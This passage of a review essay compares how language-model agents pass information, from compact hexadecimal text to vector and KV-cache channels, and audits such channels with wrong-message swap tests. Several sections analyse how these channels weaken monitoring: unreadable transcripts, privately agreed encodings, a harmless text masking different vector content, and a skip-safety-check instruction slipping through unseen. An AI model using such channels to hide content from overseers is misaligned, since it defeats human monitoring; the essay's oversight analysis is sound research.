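The 26 errors of the fixed rule in the lookup task had a simple remedy. Written as separate entries such as "E017=1", a table takes up a lot of tokens. Hexadecimal notation uses sixteen digits, 0 to 9 and A to F, so one digit can represent four yes-or-no entries: 1011 becomes B. If the receiver knows the order of the entries, nothing is lost. These are the results for Qwen 27B with 25 tables of each size:

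| Entries | Tokens as separate entries | Tokens in hexadecimal | Correct in hexadecimal, 64-token limit | Correct when asking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 124 | 19–21 | 25 | 25 |
| 64 | 460 | 28–33 | 25 | 25 |
| 256 | – | 66–78 | 22 | 25 |
| 1,024 | – | 233–251 | 18 | 25 |

For tables of up to 64 entries, the compact message removed the advantage of asking first. Most of the tokens in the separate entries had been labels and punctuation. This is consistent with the bound, which still requires more bits for a longer table.

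The larger tables did not fit within 64 tokens, so Chu and Shen raised the limit to 256. The model received all 1,024 entries and the error code but still got only 22 of 25 cases right. In two of the three failures, it confidently gave the wrong answer. When they repeated the test with identical prompts but raised the reasoning limit from 4,096 tokens to 32,768, the model got all 25 right.

The extra reasoning apparently raised the message's usable information for this reader, although three extra correct answers out of 25 is a small sample.

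One likely difficulty is counting. To look up entry 437, the model has to find the 110th digit and convert it back into four entries. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *The Position Curse* that models are surprisingly bad at locating items by position. Without written reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B found the right letter in a list of 20 about 84% of the time when counting from the start and 16% when counting from the end. With reasoning, a larger Qwen model's average accuracy on such tasks rose from 63% to 94%. Nobody has checked whether miscounting caused the three errors in the hexadecimal test, but it would explain why more reasoning helped.

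More readable messages can also be hard to use. In the maze experiment, Shi and colleagues also let two of the models pass on their full responses, including their reasoning. Success fell close to zero, even though one of the two, GPT-5.4-nano, could solve over 85% of the mazes when it had the whole map. The specifications that worked so well in the connector task were a few short facts that software had copied exactly, rather than pages of another model's reasoning.

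In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had up to 100 agents combine pieces of data to sort a list or find a maximum. On the simplest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% when partly correct answers earned credit but only 62% when answers had to be fully correct. They conclude that most failures were of utilisation, meaning that the agents had gathered the information but could not put it together. A nearly correct answer is weak evidence of that, since an agent missing one piece of data could also come close. Chu and Shen's check of which facts reached the reader is more convincing.

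### Short messages and the work of reading them

The hexadecimal table is lossless, but it is harder for people and the model to read. A person can see at once that "E017=1" means error 17 needs service, but would have to decode a string of 256 digits to learn the same thing. This is a minor problem for a monitor who knows the order of the entries, because a few lines of code can decode the table without mistakes. It would be much worse if the agents had agreed on the order privately.

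Compact prose has no such decoder. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress documents without having to keep them readable to people. The models mixed languages, symbols and emoji, and shortened the documents to 27.9% of their length while keeping 99.5% of the meaning, by the researchers' measure. University students answered questions less accurately from the compressed texts than from the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained accurate.

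A monitor could therefore ask another model to translate, but the quality of the translation would depend on which model wrote the message. DeepSeek answered 94% of questions correctly from the original texts, 90% from GPT-5.4's compressed versions and 70% from Kimi's. Such messages are at least easy to notice, because ordinary language models predict them much less well than the originals, with perplexity more than ten times as high.

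Shorter reports may not save many tokens. Ustynov (2026), in *Beyond Human-Readable*, shortened a software log by 17% using abbreviations, but the model that analysed it used 67% more tokens in total because it had to work out what the abbreviations meant. It answered all five questions correctly with either version. This was a single small test, but Kutschka and Geiger (2026), in *Notation Matters*, also found a drawback when agents used compact notations for data. One notation saved up to 27% of tokens, but accuracy was as much as 14 percentage points lower.

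For the 1,024-entry tables, asking first needed only 28 tokens of messages, but the models processed about 42,600 tokens per case in total, compared with 5,100 for the hexadecimal version. Asking first may still be better for a monitor, since the whole exchange is one question and one answer that a person can check against the manual.

### Outside the synthetic tasks

Chu and Shen can calculate the reporting loss because they chose the probabilities themselves. No one could do this for an ordinary incident report, where the possible causes and their likelihoods are unknown. Their questions have yes-or-no answers, the facts come in numbered lists, and the models are small by current standards. The three requirements should still apply in other settings, but the scores may differ.

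Their software also copied the facts from sender to receiver, so an agent could withhold a fact but not misstate it. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used medical and disaster-response cases, and planted false evidence with one agent and in the group's shared record. On average, the groups answered 64.7% of questions correctly but scored only 43.1% for restoring an accurate record, and they identified the unreliable agent 14.3% of the time. For example, a group could answer a question about the north side of a city correctly while keeping a false claim about the east side. When the researchers later used faulty medical records of this kind to write broader treatment plans, 43% of the plans conflicted with those based on the true record, a problem that a monitor could not have foreseen by checking only the first answers.

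## Systems that send vectors instead of text

Agents that share evidence in text have to choose what to write, and they often leave out the fact that matters. Several research groups try to avoid this by sending the model's vectors instead.

### Why researchers want to replace text

The first argument for sending vectors is that sampling discards the alternatives to the chosen token. *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows a calculation in which Llama 2 wrote a 9 where the right digit was 6. The model had also given some probability to 6, but a second model reading the text would receive only the 9.

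Text also contains many words that serve fluency more than the task. Liu lists politeness, hedging and reformulation, along with vague phrases such as "that approach", which the receiver has to interpret. This criticism partly conflicts with the complaint that text leaves out alternatives, because text can convey them through hedging.

The remaining argument concerns the computation spent writing and reading a message. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) timed both steps for two small models. The sender took 1,312 milliseconds to write an 80-token message, while the receiver took 32 milliseconds to read it together with the question, because a model can process existing text in parallel. A vector system therefore saves little time if its sender still has to write something first.

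### Four kinds of vector message

**CIPHER** changes only the sampling step. Pham and colleagues designed it for debates, in which two models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own:

1. The model computes a probability pᵢ for every token in the vocabulary, as usual.
2. Instead of picking one token, it averages the embeddings eᵢ of all tokens, weighted by probability: ē = Σ pᵢeᵢ.
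3. This average becomes the model's next input. The process repeats until the average is closest to the embedding of the token that ends a text.
4. The other model receives the whole series of averages in place of a written answer.

If the sender gives "valve" a probability of 55% and "pump" 40%, the vector is 0.55 e(valve) + 0.40 e(pump) plus small contributions from other tokens. People can read such a message by looking up the token nearest to each vector. Here that would probably be "valve", so a monitor would miss the information about "pump" that the vector adds. The system could also log the probabilities, which makes CIPHER easier to inspect than the systems that came after it.

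**Interlat** sends hidden states. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, use one model to plan and another to act:

1. The sender writes a plan, and the software records the last layer's hidden state just before each token.
2. A small trained network, the adapter, converts these states into a form the receiver can use.
3. The software inserts them into the receiver's input after the task description, where the words of the plan would otherwise go.

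The receiver has to learn to use these vectors. Training rewards it for correct actions and for responding differently when it gets another task's message. Training also keeps the receiver's predictions close to those it would make with the written plan. The program randomly replaces some hidden states early in each message with the embeddings of the plan's words, which makes learning more stable. Without the adapter, the receiver still wrote fluently, but its success rate fell from 70.5% to 4.1%.

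**LatentMAS** needs no training, because its agents are all copies of one model. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested it with a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver:

1. The planner reads the question. Instead of writing, it converts its last hidden state h into a new input vector hA and continues from there, for up to 80 steps.
2. The software copies the planner's KV cache from every layer. This covers both the prompt and the new steps.
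3. It places the copy in front of the critic's own cache, so the critic can attend to everything the planner processed.
4. The critic and the refiner do the same in turn, and the solver writes the answer in text.

The matrix A is needed because a model's first layer is trained to take token embeddings, which are quite different from final hidden states. Zou and colleagues compute A once by minimising ‖WA − E‖² up to a scaling factor, where W is the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores and E is the table of input embeddings. A therefore maps a hidden state that points towards the row for "valve" in W to a vector near the input embedding of "valve".

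**Cache-to-Cache**, the system of Fu and colleagues, links different models. Both of them read the same question:

1. The software matches each of the receiver's tokens with the sender's token that covers most of the same characters. It also pairs the two models' layers, starting from the last.
2. For each pair of layers, a trained network called a fuser takes both caches and computes a correction.
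3. The software adds this correction to the receiver's cache, unless a trained gate has switched it off for that layer.
4. The receiver writes its answer using the corrected cache.

Training changes only the fuser, not the two models. In one pairing, the fuser had 478 million parameters, about 80% as many as the receiver's 596 million.

Fu and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows why such caches are hard to monitor. They had a model read some worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the examples' part of the cache. The model answered 62.3% of questions correctly, compared with 58.4% when it had never seen the examples and 63.4% when it kept them. The vectors for the question therefore retained most of the benefit of the examples. A monitor who knew only which words those vectors belonged to could not tell that the model had read the examples.

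### What "lossless" means in LatentMAS

Zou and colleagues describe their transfer as lossless and support this with a theorem that an agent produces the same output whether it receives the previous agent's cache or reprocesses that agent's inputs and latent steps. The proof goes layer by layer and relies on the fact that keys and values depend only on a model's parameters and input, so the same model recomputes the same cache from the same input and produces the same output.

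The theorem proves that copying the cache is a safe shortcut, but it does not compare vectors with a text message. It applies equally to agents that reason in text, since copying the cache of a written plan gives the same result as reading the plan again in the same context. It also doesn't show that the latent steps contain everything useful the agent could have worked out, or that the next agent uses them well. If the planner makes a mistake, the next agent receives it unchanged in the cache.

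Another theorem in the paper implies that one latent step can carry as much information as 236 to 471 tokens, depending on the model. This is again a calculation of capacity, which assumes that every dimension of a hidden state can independently express a meaning, its opposite or nothing, and counts the combinations.

### Accuracy gains

Du and colleagues tested Interlat on Alfworld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks by giving commands such as "open" or "heat". These are the success rates with Qwen2.5-7B:

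| Version | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Interlat | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| Interlat with the written plan instead of vectors | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| Interlat with no message | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Separate model fine-tuned on full written plans | 67.1% | 64.9% |
| Separate model fine-tuned without plans | 65.7% | 62.7% |

The second row probably understates how well text works. Du and colleagues describe it as a comparison under matched training conditions, but they do not say that they retrained the receiver to use text. The version with no message has exactly the same score on seen tasks as a test that cut the vector message to zero length, which suggests that they trained one receiver on vectors and then changed its input. That receiver's training included words from the plans, so text was not entirely new to it, but the model fine-tuned on full written plans is a fairer comparison.

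Against that model, Interlat's lead shrank from 6.2 points to 3.3 on seen tasks and was 0.5 on unseen ones. With the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, it led by 3.3 points on seen tasks and 6.7 on unseen ones, and with Llama-3.1-8B by 1.4 and 0.1. Interlat's receiver also had the extra training objectives, so even these differences may not be due to the vectors alone.

On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the model fine-tuned on written plans scored 38.4% overall, against 36.9% for Interlat. Interlat led only at Level 5, the hardest, with 15.8% against 15.1%. Du and colleagues suggest that writing helps with easier problems by narrowing the search, but forces a model to commit too early on hard ones. The idea is plausible, but a lead of 0.7 points at one level is weak evidence for it.

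CIPHER provides better evidence that the alternatives matter. It beat debates in text by 0.5 to 5 points, though some of these gains are within the noise. On school mathematics, Llama 2 scored 66.0% with CIPHER and 64.8% with text, but repeated text debates varied by about 2.4 points. Pham and colleagues got stronger evidence by using averaged embeddings at only some positions. Using them only where the model was uncertain worked about as well as using them everywhere, and much better than using them only where it was confident. These were models from 2023, and newer ones may be better at expressing doubt in words.

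LatentMAS's headline gain of 14.6% is relative to a single model. The average gain over the same four agents exchanging text was 2.8%, and the equivalent gain was 4.6% in a second arrangement where several specialists report to a summariser. The 2.8% is probably a relative improvement, because the differences for the Qwen3 models average only about 1.5 percentage points. On the AIME mathematics competitions, a typical gain of 3.3 points is one more problem solved out of 30.

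Zou and colleagues also tried replacing only the agents' reasoning or only the link between them. Here are the results for Qwen3-8B, with the all-text system from their main experiment added:

| Reasoning | Link | School maths | Programming | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 92.3% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Text | Cache | 90.1% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Vectors | Text, last 128 tokens only | 85.5% | 66.4% | 65.9% |
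| Vectors | Cache | 93.8% | 74.6% | 75.3% |

They conclude that both components contribute. But in the first two rows, where agents reasoned in text, sending the cache instead of the text lowered accuracy on all three tests. The system did best when the agents also reasoned in vectors, so communication alone can't explain its advantage over text. The third row is a poor test of text because a 128-token limit would handicap any message.

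Cache-to-Cache beat text by about 3 to 5 points on average, depending on the sender. Its fuser had learned from 500,000 examples, though, while the models that exchanged text had no such training. With Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver, the average scores on four multiple-choice tests were:

| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, fine-tuned | 41.5% |
| Text from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.6% |
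| Cache from a copy of the receiver | 46.4% |
| Cache from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.0% |

A copy of the receiver that had read the same question produced most of the improvement, even though it had no new facts to add. The trained fuser apparently helps the receiver make better use of the information it already has, and the second model itself may contribute as little as 1.5 points. It is therefore unclear whether gains from sending vectors generally depend on the content of the message.

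### Sending only what the receiver needs

A full KV cache is large. According to *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (September 2026), each token position takes up 144 kibibytes in Qwen3-8B, so an agent that has read 40,000 tokens would send about 5.9 gigabytes. The cache also takes up room in the receiver's context. When three agents each read that many tokens and each sent its full cache, the receiver had too little space left to answer any of the questions.

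Most of the prompt positions in LatentMAS caches seem to be unnecessary. In *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay*, Li, An and Du (2026) kept only 10% to 20% of them and added a small correction for the rest. Accuracy stayed close to that of the full cache on nine benchmarks and was higher on several.

CacheBack makes the selection depend on the receiver's question:

1. The sender reads its documents and takes some latent steps, as in LatentMAS.
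2. The software adds the receiver's question at the end and measures how much attention each word of the question pays to each earlier position.
3. Each position gets a score of Q × C². Q is the average attention it receives, and C is larger if that attention comes mainly from a few words.
4. The sender transmits the positions with the highest scores.

C matters for a question such as "What is the highest elevation of the five largest US states?" A number giving an elevation might get strong attention from the word "elevation" and almost none from the other words, so a plain average would rank it too low.

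In the main test, three agents read different Wikipedia pages and a fourth answered a question about them. The agents that wrote text reports saw the receiver's question too, so both groups knew what to look for. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every required part:

| Model | Share of positions sent | Correct with text | Correct with CacheBack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1/4 | 40.7% | 55.3% |
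| Ministral 3 14B | 1/32 | 38.7% | 59.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1/4 | 52.0% | 59.3% |
| Nemotron Nano 2 12B | 1/8 | 38.7% | 50.0% |

These are the largest accuracy gains of any system here, and the comparison is fairer than most, but it used only 50 questions and did not control for message length. At a quarter of 120,000 source tokens, a vector message has 30,000 positions, so it leaves out less than a written report. Length may not explain all of the gains, since Ministral gained the most with only about 4,000 positions.

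Many of the selected positions come straight from the source documents, and the system can send those as ordinary token IDs instead of vectors. Much of the message would then be excerpts that a monitor could read. CacheBack's advantage may therefore come partly from quoting the source where the text agents summarised it. Text messages can also include quotations, and software could copy the passages so that a model doesn't have to write them out.

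### Speed gains

The evidence for speed is stronger. LatentMAS was on average 4 times as fast as the same agents using text and generated 71% fewer tokens. In the arrangement with specialists, it was 4.3 times as fast and generated 84% fewer tokens. CacheBack cut the median time per question from 612 to 192 seconds for Qwen3-8B, but only from 131 to 102 seconds for Nemotron. In Fu and colleagues' timing test, Cache-to-Cache took 445 milliseconds, compared with 1,596 for text, because it combined the caches in 90 milliseconds instead of writing 80 tokens.

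These figures compare one team of agents with another, but a single model is often faster than either. On the 2024 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B took 421 seconds alone, 688 with LatentMAS and 2,808 with agents that exchanged text.

Interlat's best speed and best accuracy come from different versions. Its full message takes 9.2 seconds to produce because the sender writes the plan first. The reported 24-fold speed-up applies when the sender takes 0.39 seconds to produce only eight vectors, without writing any text. With an untrained sender, these short messages led to success on 64.0% of seen tasks and 57.5% of unseen ones. Training the sender raised these rates to 66.4% and 60.5% and cut the time to 0.20 seconds, but on unseen tasks the receiver still did slightly worse than with no message.

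Sending vectors can also be slower than writing. Liu gives the condition for saving time as

t_saved > t_setup + S/B + t_align + t_inject,

where S is the size of the message, B is the speed of the connection, and the other terms are the time needed to set up the transfer, convert the vectors and insert them into the receiver. A cache of 5.9 gigabytes takes about 13 milliseconds over the fast links between processors in one server (450 gigabytes per second). Over Wi-Fi at 300 megabits per second it takes more than two and a half minutes. In the CacheBack study, three agents needed a median of only 73 seconds to read their pages and write their reports.

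### What the systems require and what people can still read

Anyone can connect two models that read English by passing text between them, but connecting them with vectors has stricter requirements. CIPHER requires models that share a vocabulary, and LatentMAS requires agents with the same layer structure. Interlat and Cache-to-Cache can connect different families of models, but only after training. Developers also need access to a model's internal vectors, which companies that sell models through an online interface usually don't provide.

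The main drawback for oversight is the loss of a readable transcript. Pham and colleagues argue that people do not necessarily need to understand what models tell each other during a debate. Fu and colleagues list the absence of explicit text as a possible privacy benefit, but it also prevents a monitor from reading the exchange. The privacy is not secure either, since CacheBack warns that its messages derive from the sender's private context and are not guaranteed to be confidential.

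Developers may still have some text to read when agents exchange vectors. In the full version of Interlat, the developer can save the plan that the sender wrote, although the receiver gets the hidden states behind it and may learn more from them than the words convey. LatentMAS has a debug mode in which each agent also writes a text from the same context, but only the vectors go to the next agent. Zou and colleagues checked these texts for 100 school mathematics problems. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and contained an error in 18 of the 20 cases where the answer was wrong.

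The text can help a developer find where a calculation failed. But it is a second response to the same prompt, not a translation of the vectors, and both may go wrong simply because the problem is hard. If an agent wrote a harmless explanation and passed on something else in the vectors, comparing the text with the final answer might not reveal it.

Liu concludes that the evidence doesn't show that vectors are generally better than text, and favours a hybrid. Agents would use text for final answers and justifications, which people need to check, and vectors for intermediate messages. This division suits users better than monitors, because an instruction to skip a safety check would be an intermediate message sent as a vector, and the final answer might never mention it.

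For agents that belong to different organisations or need strict auditing, Liu proposes sending a short text along with the vectors. The text would state what the message commits the sender to, and the vectors would supply the detail. A cryptographic link between the two could show that nobody altered the vectors in transit. Liu acknowledges that a legitimate sender could still transmit something harmful, so the system would also have to check that the text and the vectors agree in meaning, which a monitor cannot do by reading the text alone.

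## Tests that swap the vector message for a wrong one

A vector message can improve a receiver's answers without carrying any information specific to the question. It may indicate the type of task or the answer format, which a message about any similar question could also do. Two groups tested this in 2026 by giving the receiver a vector message from a different question. If the receiver does equally well with the wrong message, the benefit of the right one can't come from information specific to the question.

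### What each replacement controls for

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, mainly tested LatentMAS, in which copies of one model pass on their KV caches. They kept the receiver, its prompt and the size of the cache the same, and changed only the contents:

| Cache the receiver gets | What lower accuracy would mean |
|---|---|
| From another question in the same batch | The receiver was using content specific to its own question |
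| From a sender that saw irrelevant facts | The receiver was using the relevant facts |
| Zeros | The real cache helped in some way, or the zeros did damage |
| Random noise with the real cache's average and spread | The same, but damage is more likely |

The main measure is what they call the pairing effect:

τ = E[Y | Cᵢ] − E[Y | C_π(i)].

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, Cᵢ is the cache for question i, and C_π(i) is the cache for the other question. The software shuffles the caches within a batch so that every receiver gets a wrong one. Both conditions therefore use the same caches, and a difference in accuracy can only come from which receiver got which cache. Replacing the caches with zeros or noise is less informative because such caches never appear in training, and a model may fail just because they are unfamiliar.

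### Facts that only the sender has

A test that finds no effect means little unless it could have detected one. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a task that the receiver could not solve alone. The sender saw four invented facts, for example that "invyqqz" keeps the signal word "zevrlel". The receiver had to choose which of four names went with a given word. Software made up the names and words for each question, so no model could have memorised them.

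With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered 500 of 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender had been given irrelevant facts, it answered 23–25% correctly, about the same as guessing. With another question's cache it answered only 11% correctly, because in about 64% of cases it chose the letter that would have been right for the other question. It chose that letter in 21–23% of cases when the cache held irrelevant facts.

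The vectors carried the facts, and the receiver used them. Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's phi-4 also got at least 498 of 500 right with the correct cache. Qwen3-8B's result was the same when the facts came in short paragraphs of prose. Mistral-Nemo got only 84–86% right.

The researchers also put the facts directly into the receiver's prompt as text. Qwen3-8B again got 500 of 500 right, and Mistral-Nemo got at least 499, more than it got with vectors. Cheng and colleagues included this condition to check that the task works, and they warn against reading it as a baseline for a text channel. Software copied the facts word for word, so no agent had to decide what to write, the step where the models that summarised medical records made most of their mistakes. Mistral-Nemo could use the facts when they were in its prompt, so in the vector test something went wrong in the transfer or use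 of the cache.

### Questions the receiver can answer alone

The usual benchmarks for these systems are different, because the receiver has the whole question and the sender has no private facts. On these, Cheng and colleagues ran 500 questions five times for each condition. The tests were school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and medical exams (MedQA):

| Model and test | Right cache | Another question's cache | No cache |
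|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school maths | 90.8% | 89.2% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 88.3% | 88.1% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, school maths | 93.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 96.6% | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, medical exams | 75.2% | 74.8% | 64.2% |

The right cache and the wrong one gave nearly the same results. For Qwen3-4B, both were worse than no cache at all.

The researchers used an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. The test requires the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie within a margin chosen in advance, here 2.8 percentage points either way. All seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark passed, including two with Qwen3-14B, though Qwen3-4B on school maths still showed a 1.5-point advantage for the right cache. Mistral-Nemo showed no advantage, but its results were too uncertain to establish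 equivalence.

The margin comes from LatentMAS's reported average gain of 2.8% over text. That gain was probably only about 1.5 points for the Qwen3 models, so the margin is rather wide. In the researchers' sensitivity check, four of the seven combinations still pass with a margin of 1.5 points. The evidence against a large benefit from question-specific content is therefore strong, but a benefit of a point or two remains possible in some cases.

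Most of the mathematics and science questions came from the benchmarks' training sets, which the models might have memorised. When the researchers repeated the Qwen3-8B mathematics test on 500 official test questions, the score was 0.6 points lower with the right cache than with the wrong one.

The medical exams show how much the choice of control matters. These are the apparent benefits of the right cache, which led to 75.2% correct answers:

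| Compared with | Accuracy there | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0% | 75.2 points |
| Zeros | 60.5% | 14.7 points |
| No cache | 64.2% | 11.0 points |
| Another question's cache | 74.8% | 0.4 points |

Only 0.4 of the 14.7 points depended on having the right question's cache. Another 10.6 came from having any question's cache, and the remaining 3.7 were damage from the zeros. A researcher who tried only zeros might have wrongly concluded that the cache conveyed a lot about each question.

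Part of the general benefit was better formatting. Without a cache, the software could not find a valid answer in 554 of 2,500 responses and counted them as wrong. With the right cache, it failed on only 34. The cache produced about 275 more correct answers in total, so better formatting could account for the whole gain if about half of the recovered responses were correct. Cheng and colleagues conclude only that better formatting explains part of the gain.

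A monitor can't infer from a benchmark that a link will carry nothing important in use. The same link that made almost no difference on school maths transferred private facts almost perfectly when the sender had some. Averages can also hide rare messages. If one cache in 500 carried an instruction to skip a safety check, losing that message in the swap would change accuracy by at most 0.2 points, far too little for this test to detect.

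### Two systems that conveyed less

Cheng and colleagues gave the task with invented facts to two more systems. KVComm reduces the size of the message by sending only selected layers of the cache, here 11 of 36. Cache-to-Cache uses a trained network, the fuser, to connect different models, and the researchers tested the released version that links Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B. In all three systems the receiver was Qwen3-8B:

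| System | Right cache | Another question's cache | Irrelevant facts | Zeros | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% | 24% | 2% | 100% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% | 24% | 24% | 99.8% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23% | 23% | 21% | 6% | 99.8% |

KVComm transferred some facts, but its advantage over a wrong cache was only about a tenth of LatentMAS's. Its layers had even been chosen using sample questions of the same kind, which should have helped.

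Cache-to-Cache showed no sign of transferring the facts. The difference between the right and wrong caches was +2.0, +0.6 and −1.8 points in the three runs. A real cache scored 17 points higher than zeros, so the receiver was responding to the fuser's output, but someone who compared only those two conditions would have attributed the gain to communication.

The researchers repeated the test with the facts in prose and again found no reliable difference. This makes it less likely that the first result arose only because Cache-to-Cache's developers trained the fuser on ordinary language, while the task used lists of made-up words. A better defence is that the system's main tests used a much smaller receiver and gave both models the same question. A fuser trained in that situation may never have learned to convey information that only the sender had. Cheng and colleagues therefore don't dispute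 the system's benchmark gains, but their result fits the earlier finding that most of those gains remained when the sender was a copy of the receiver with no new information.

### A 15-point gain in two parts

On harder mathematics, the right message may matter more. Zhang and Emu also tested LatentMAS with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and included MATH-500, a set of competition problems. They split the total effect of a message into two parts:

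right message − no message = (wrong message − no message) + (right message − wrong message).

The first bracket is what a message from another problem in the same set achieves. The second is what depends on the problem at hand. The results are in percentage points:

| Model and test | Total effect | Survives a wrong message | Needs the right message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
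| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |

More than half of the 15-point gain on MATH-500 did not require the right message. On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, receiving a message at all hurt, but the right content made up for most of the damage, so the total effect was small. With Qwen3-8B, receiving a message helped and the right content slightly hurt.

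*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* reports that the hidden states of another four-agent system revealed almost perfectly what type of task the agents were doing and which role each agent had. A message from the wrong mathematics problem could therefore still help by prompting the receiver to work like the final solver in a team on a mathematics test. Nobody has shown that this caused the gain in Zhang and Emu's experiment, but it would explain why so much of the gain survived the swap.

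Their samples are small. The MATH-500 results come from a single run per model, on 60 problems for Qwen3-4B and 40 for Qwen3-8B. The 6.67-point figure for Qwen3-4B therefore amounts to four problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 12.5. On GSM8K, they used 100 problems in three runs for Qwen3-4B and 60 in two runs for Qwen3-8B. Cheng and colleagues' much larger test found that the right message had an advantage of 1.5 points instead of 5.17 for Qwen3-4B, and no advantage for Qwen3-8B. Some of the reversal is therefore probably noise, although the two groups may also have used different settings.

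Zhang and Emu also had the receiver produce a vector message for itself, using the same amount of computation as the sender, which the other group did not do. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored about 2 points higher with its own message than with the sender's, though the difference could be due to chance. So even question-specific content need not come from a second agent.

On MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, however, the sender's message beat the receiver's own by 10 points. Together with the figures in the table, this means that the receiver's own message was no better than no message, while a sender's message about a different problem helped by 8 points. The sender's role or style may have mattered more than its reasoning about the problem. The test used only 40 problems, so this is weak evidence.

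The researchers also measured how far a message changed the receiver's predictions, a form of the positive listening test. On GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a message could greatly change the receiver's prediction of the first word without improving its answers. A monitor therefore can't tell whether messages help a receiver just by observing that it reacts strongly to them.

### What the vectors carried

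When content does get through, it may be something text could have conveyed easily. Cheng and colleagues also tried a LatentMAS setting that keeps only the newest reasoning vectors and discards the rest of the cache, including the input text. Accuracy on the invented facts fell from 100% to about 3.5%, whether the receiver was given the right cache or the wrong one. This suggests that the facts had reached the receiver through the stored input text, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The receiver also stopped giving readable answers about four times out of five, so it may have been unable to use the vectors at all.

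A similar doubt applies to *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, where swapping messages had a large effect. Diffusion language models start with a text full of blanks and revise it repeatedly, so agents can exchange vectors while still working on their answers. In one test, two agents each held one of the two facts needed to answer an eight-option science question. The receiving agent got 72.6% right with no message, 80.8% with the correct message and 46.8% with a message from a question with a different answer.

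The message was four vectors of 128 numbers, which take up 8,192 bits. But the vectors were trained to preserve the correct option, and naming one of eight options takes only 3 bits. The sender may therefore have passed on little more than its preferred answer, which it could have conveyed in words a monitor can read, such as "Probably C". This would explain why the wrong message was so harmful. It might also explain why a single exchange just before the final decision did better than four earlier ones (87.8%), since by then the sender had finished processing its own evidence.

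Another of the study's tasks required an early exchange. One agent knew which of ten codes to look up, and the other had the table. They got every case right with two exchanges, one for the request and one for the reply, but only 10.8% with a single late exchange. Agents communicating in vectors still needed to ask before answering, as Chu and Shen found with text.

Wenzel (2026), in *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, compared the two channels directly to find what text loses. The study's premise was that a model may understand complex concepts that it can't fully put into words. Wenzel used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical form.

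A simple classifier identified the concept being communicated 99.4% of the time from the sparse features and 80.4% from the text channel. When the information was converted to text and fed back into a model, 88% of the original features disappeared and different ones took their place.

Yet the vectors never did better than text when agents had to use the concepts in tasks across languages, and adding the features to a text message did not help. Wenzel concludes that the lost features mostly or entirely encoded surface form, such as wording, and little that mattered for the task. Like the shift in the fault report, they were details the receiver did not need. Wenzel cautions that the tasks may have been too simple and that more complex concepts might give a different result.

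### What a fair comparison with text would need

Neither audit measured how much information text loses, because both compared one vector message with another. But they do show that on questions the receiver can answer alone, a higher score for vectors is not good evidence that text left out something important, since vectors about a different question often score about as well.

Direct comparisons give mixed results. *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* found that removing the transfer between agents either made no difference to results on mathematics and science or improved them. On programming, agents exchanging vectors did better than a single agent, and agents exchanging text did substantially better still but were much slower. In the LatentMAS developers' own programming tests, however, agents did better exchanging vectors than text.

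The strongest evidence for vectors comes from CacheBack, where the senders read documents that the receiver had not seen. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* also includes a content test, in which the researchers used an irrelevant question about a small-business loan to select which parts of the cache to send. The receiver still answered the original question. With one-sixteenth of the positions sent, accuracy fell from 46% to 23%, so the content of the messages mattered.

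The study also measured how much of the required information reached the receiver. With Qwen3-8B, 89.5% arrived through text reports and 95.8% through CacheBack at its best setting. This small gap can make a large difference to accuracy when an answer needs several facts. If a question requires five facts and each arrives independently, all five arrive 57% of the time at the lower rate and 81% at the higher one. But the text reports were much shorter than the vector messages, so the omissions may be due more to how little the agents wrote than to the limits of text.

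A message can also lose information through its wording. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) had one model describe a tree-structured expression in ordinary language and another reconstruct it. Phrases such as "three plus four times two" are ambiguous without brackets. The accuracy of the strongest models' descriptions fell from 88% to 71% as the expressions became more complex. To separate the loss in the wording from the reader's mistakes, the researchers also had models read the expressions in exact notations such as JSON, a text format for data. They call the difference between the results for exact notations and ordinary language the natural-language tax. These notations are text too, so a poor result for English sentences doesn't mean that a readable channel has to lose the information.

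A fair test would need at least these conditions:

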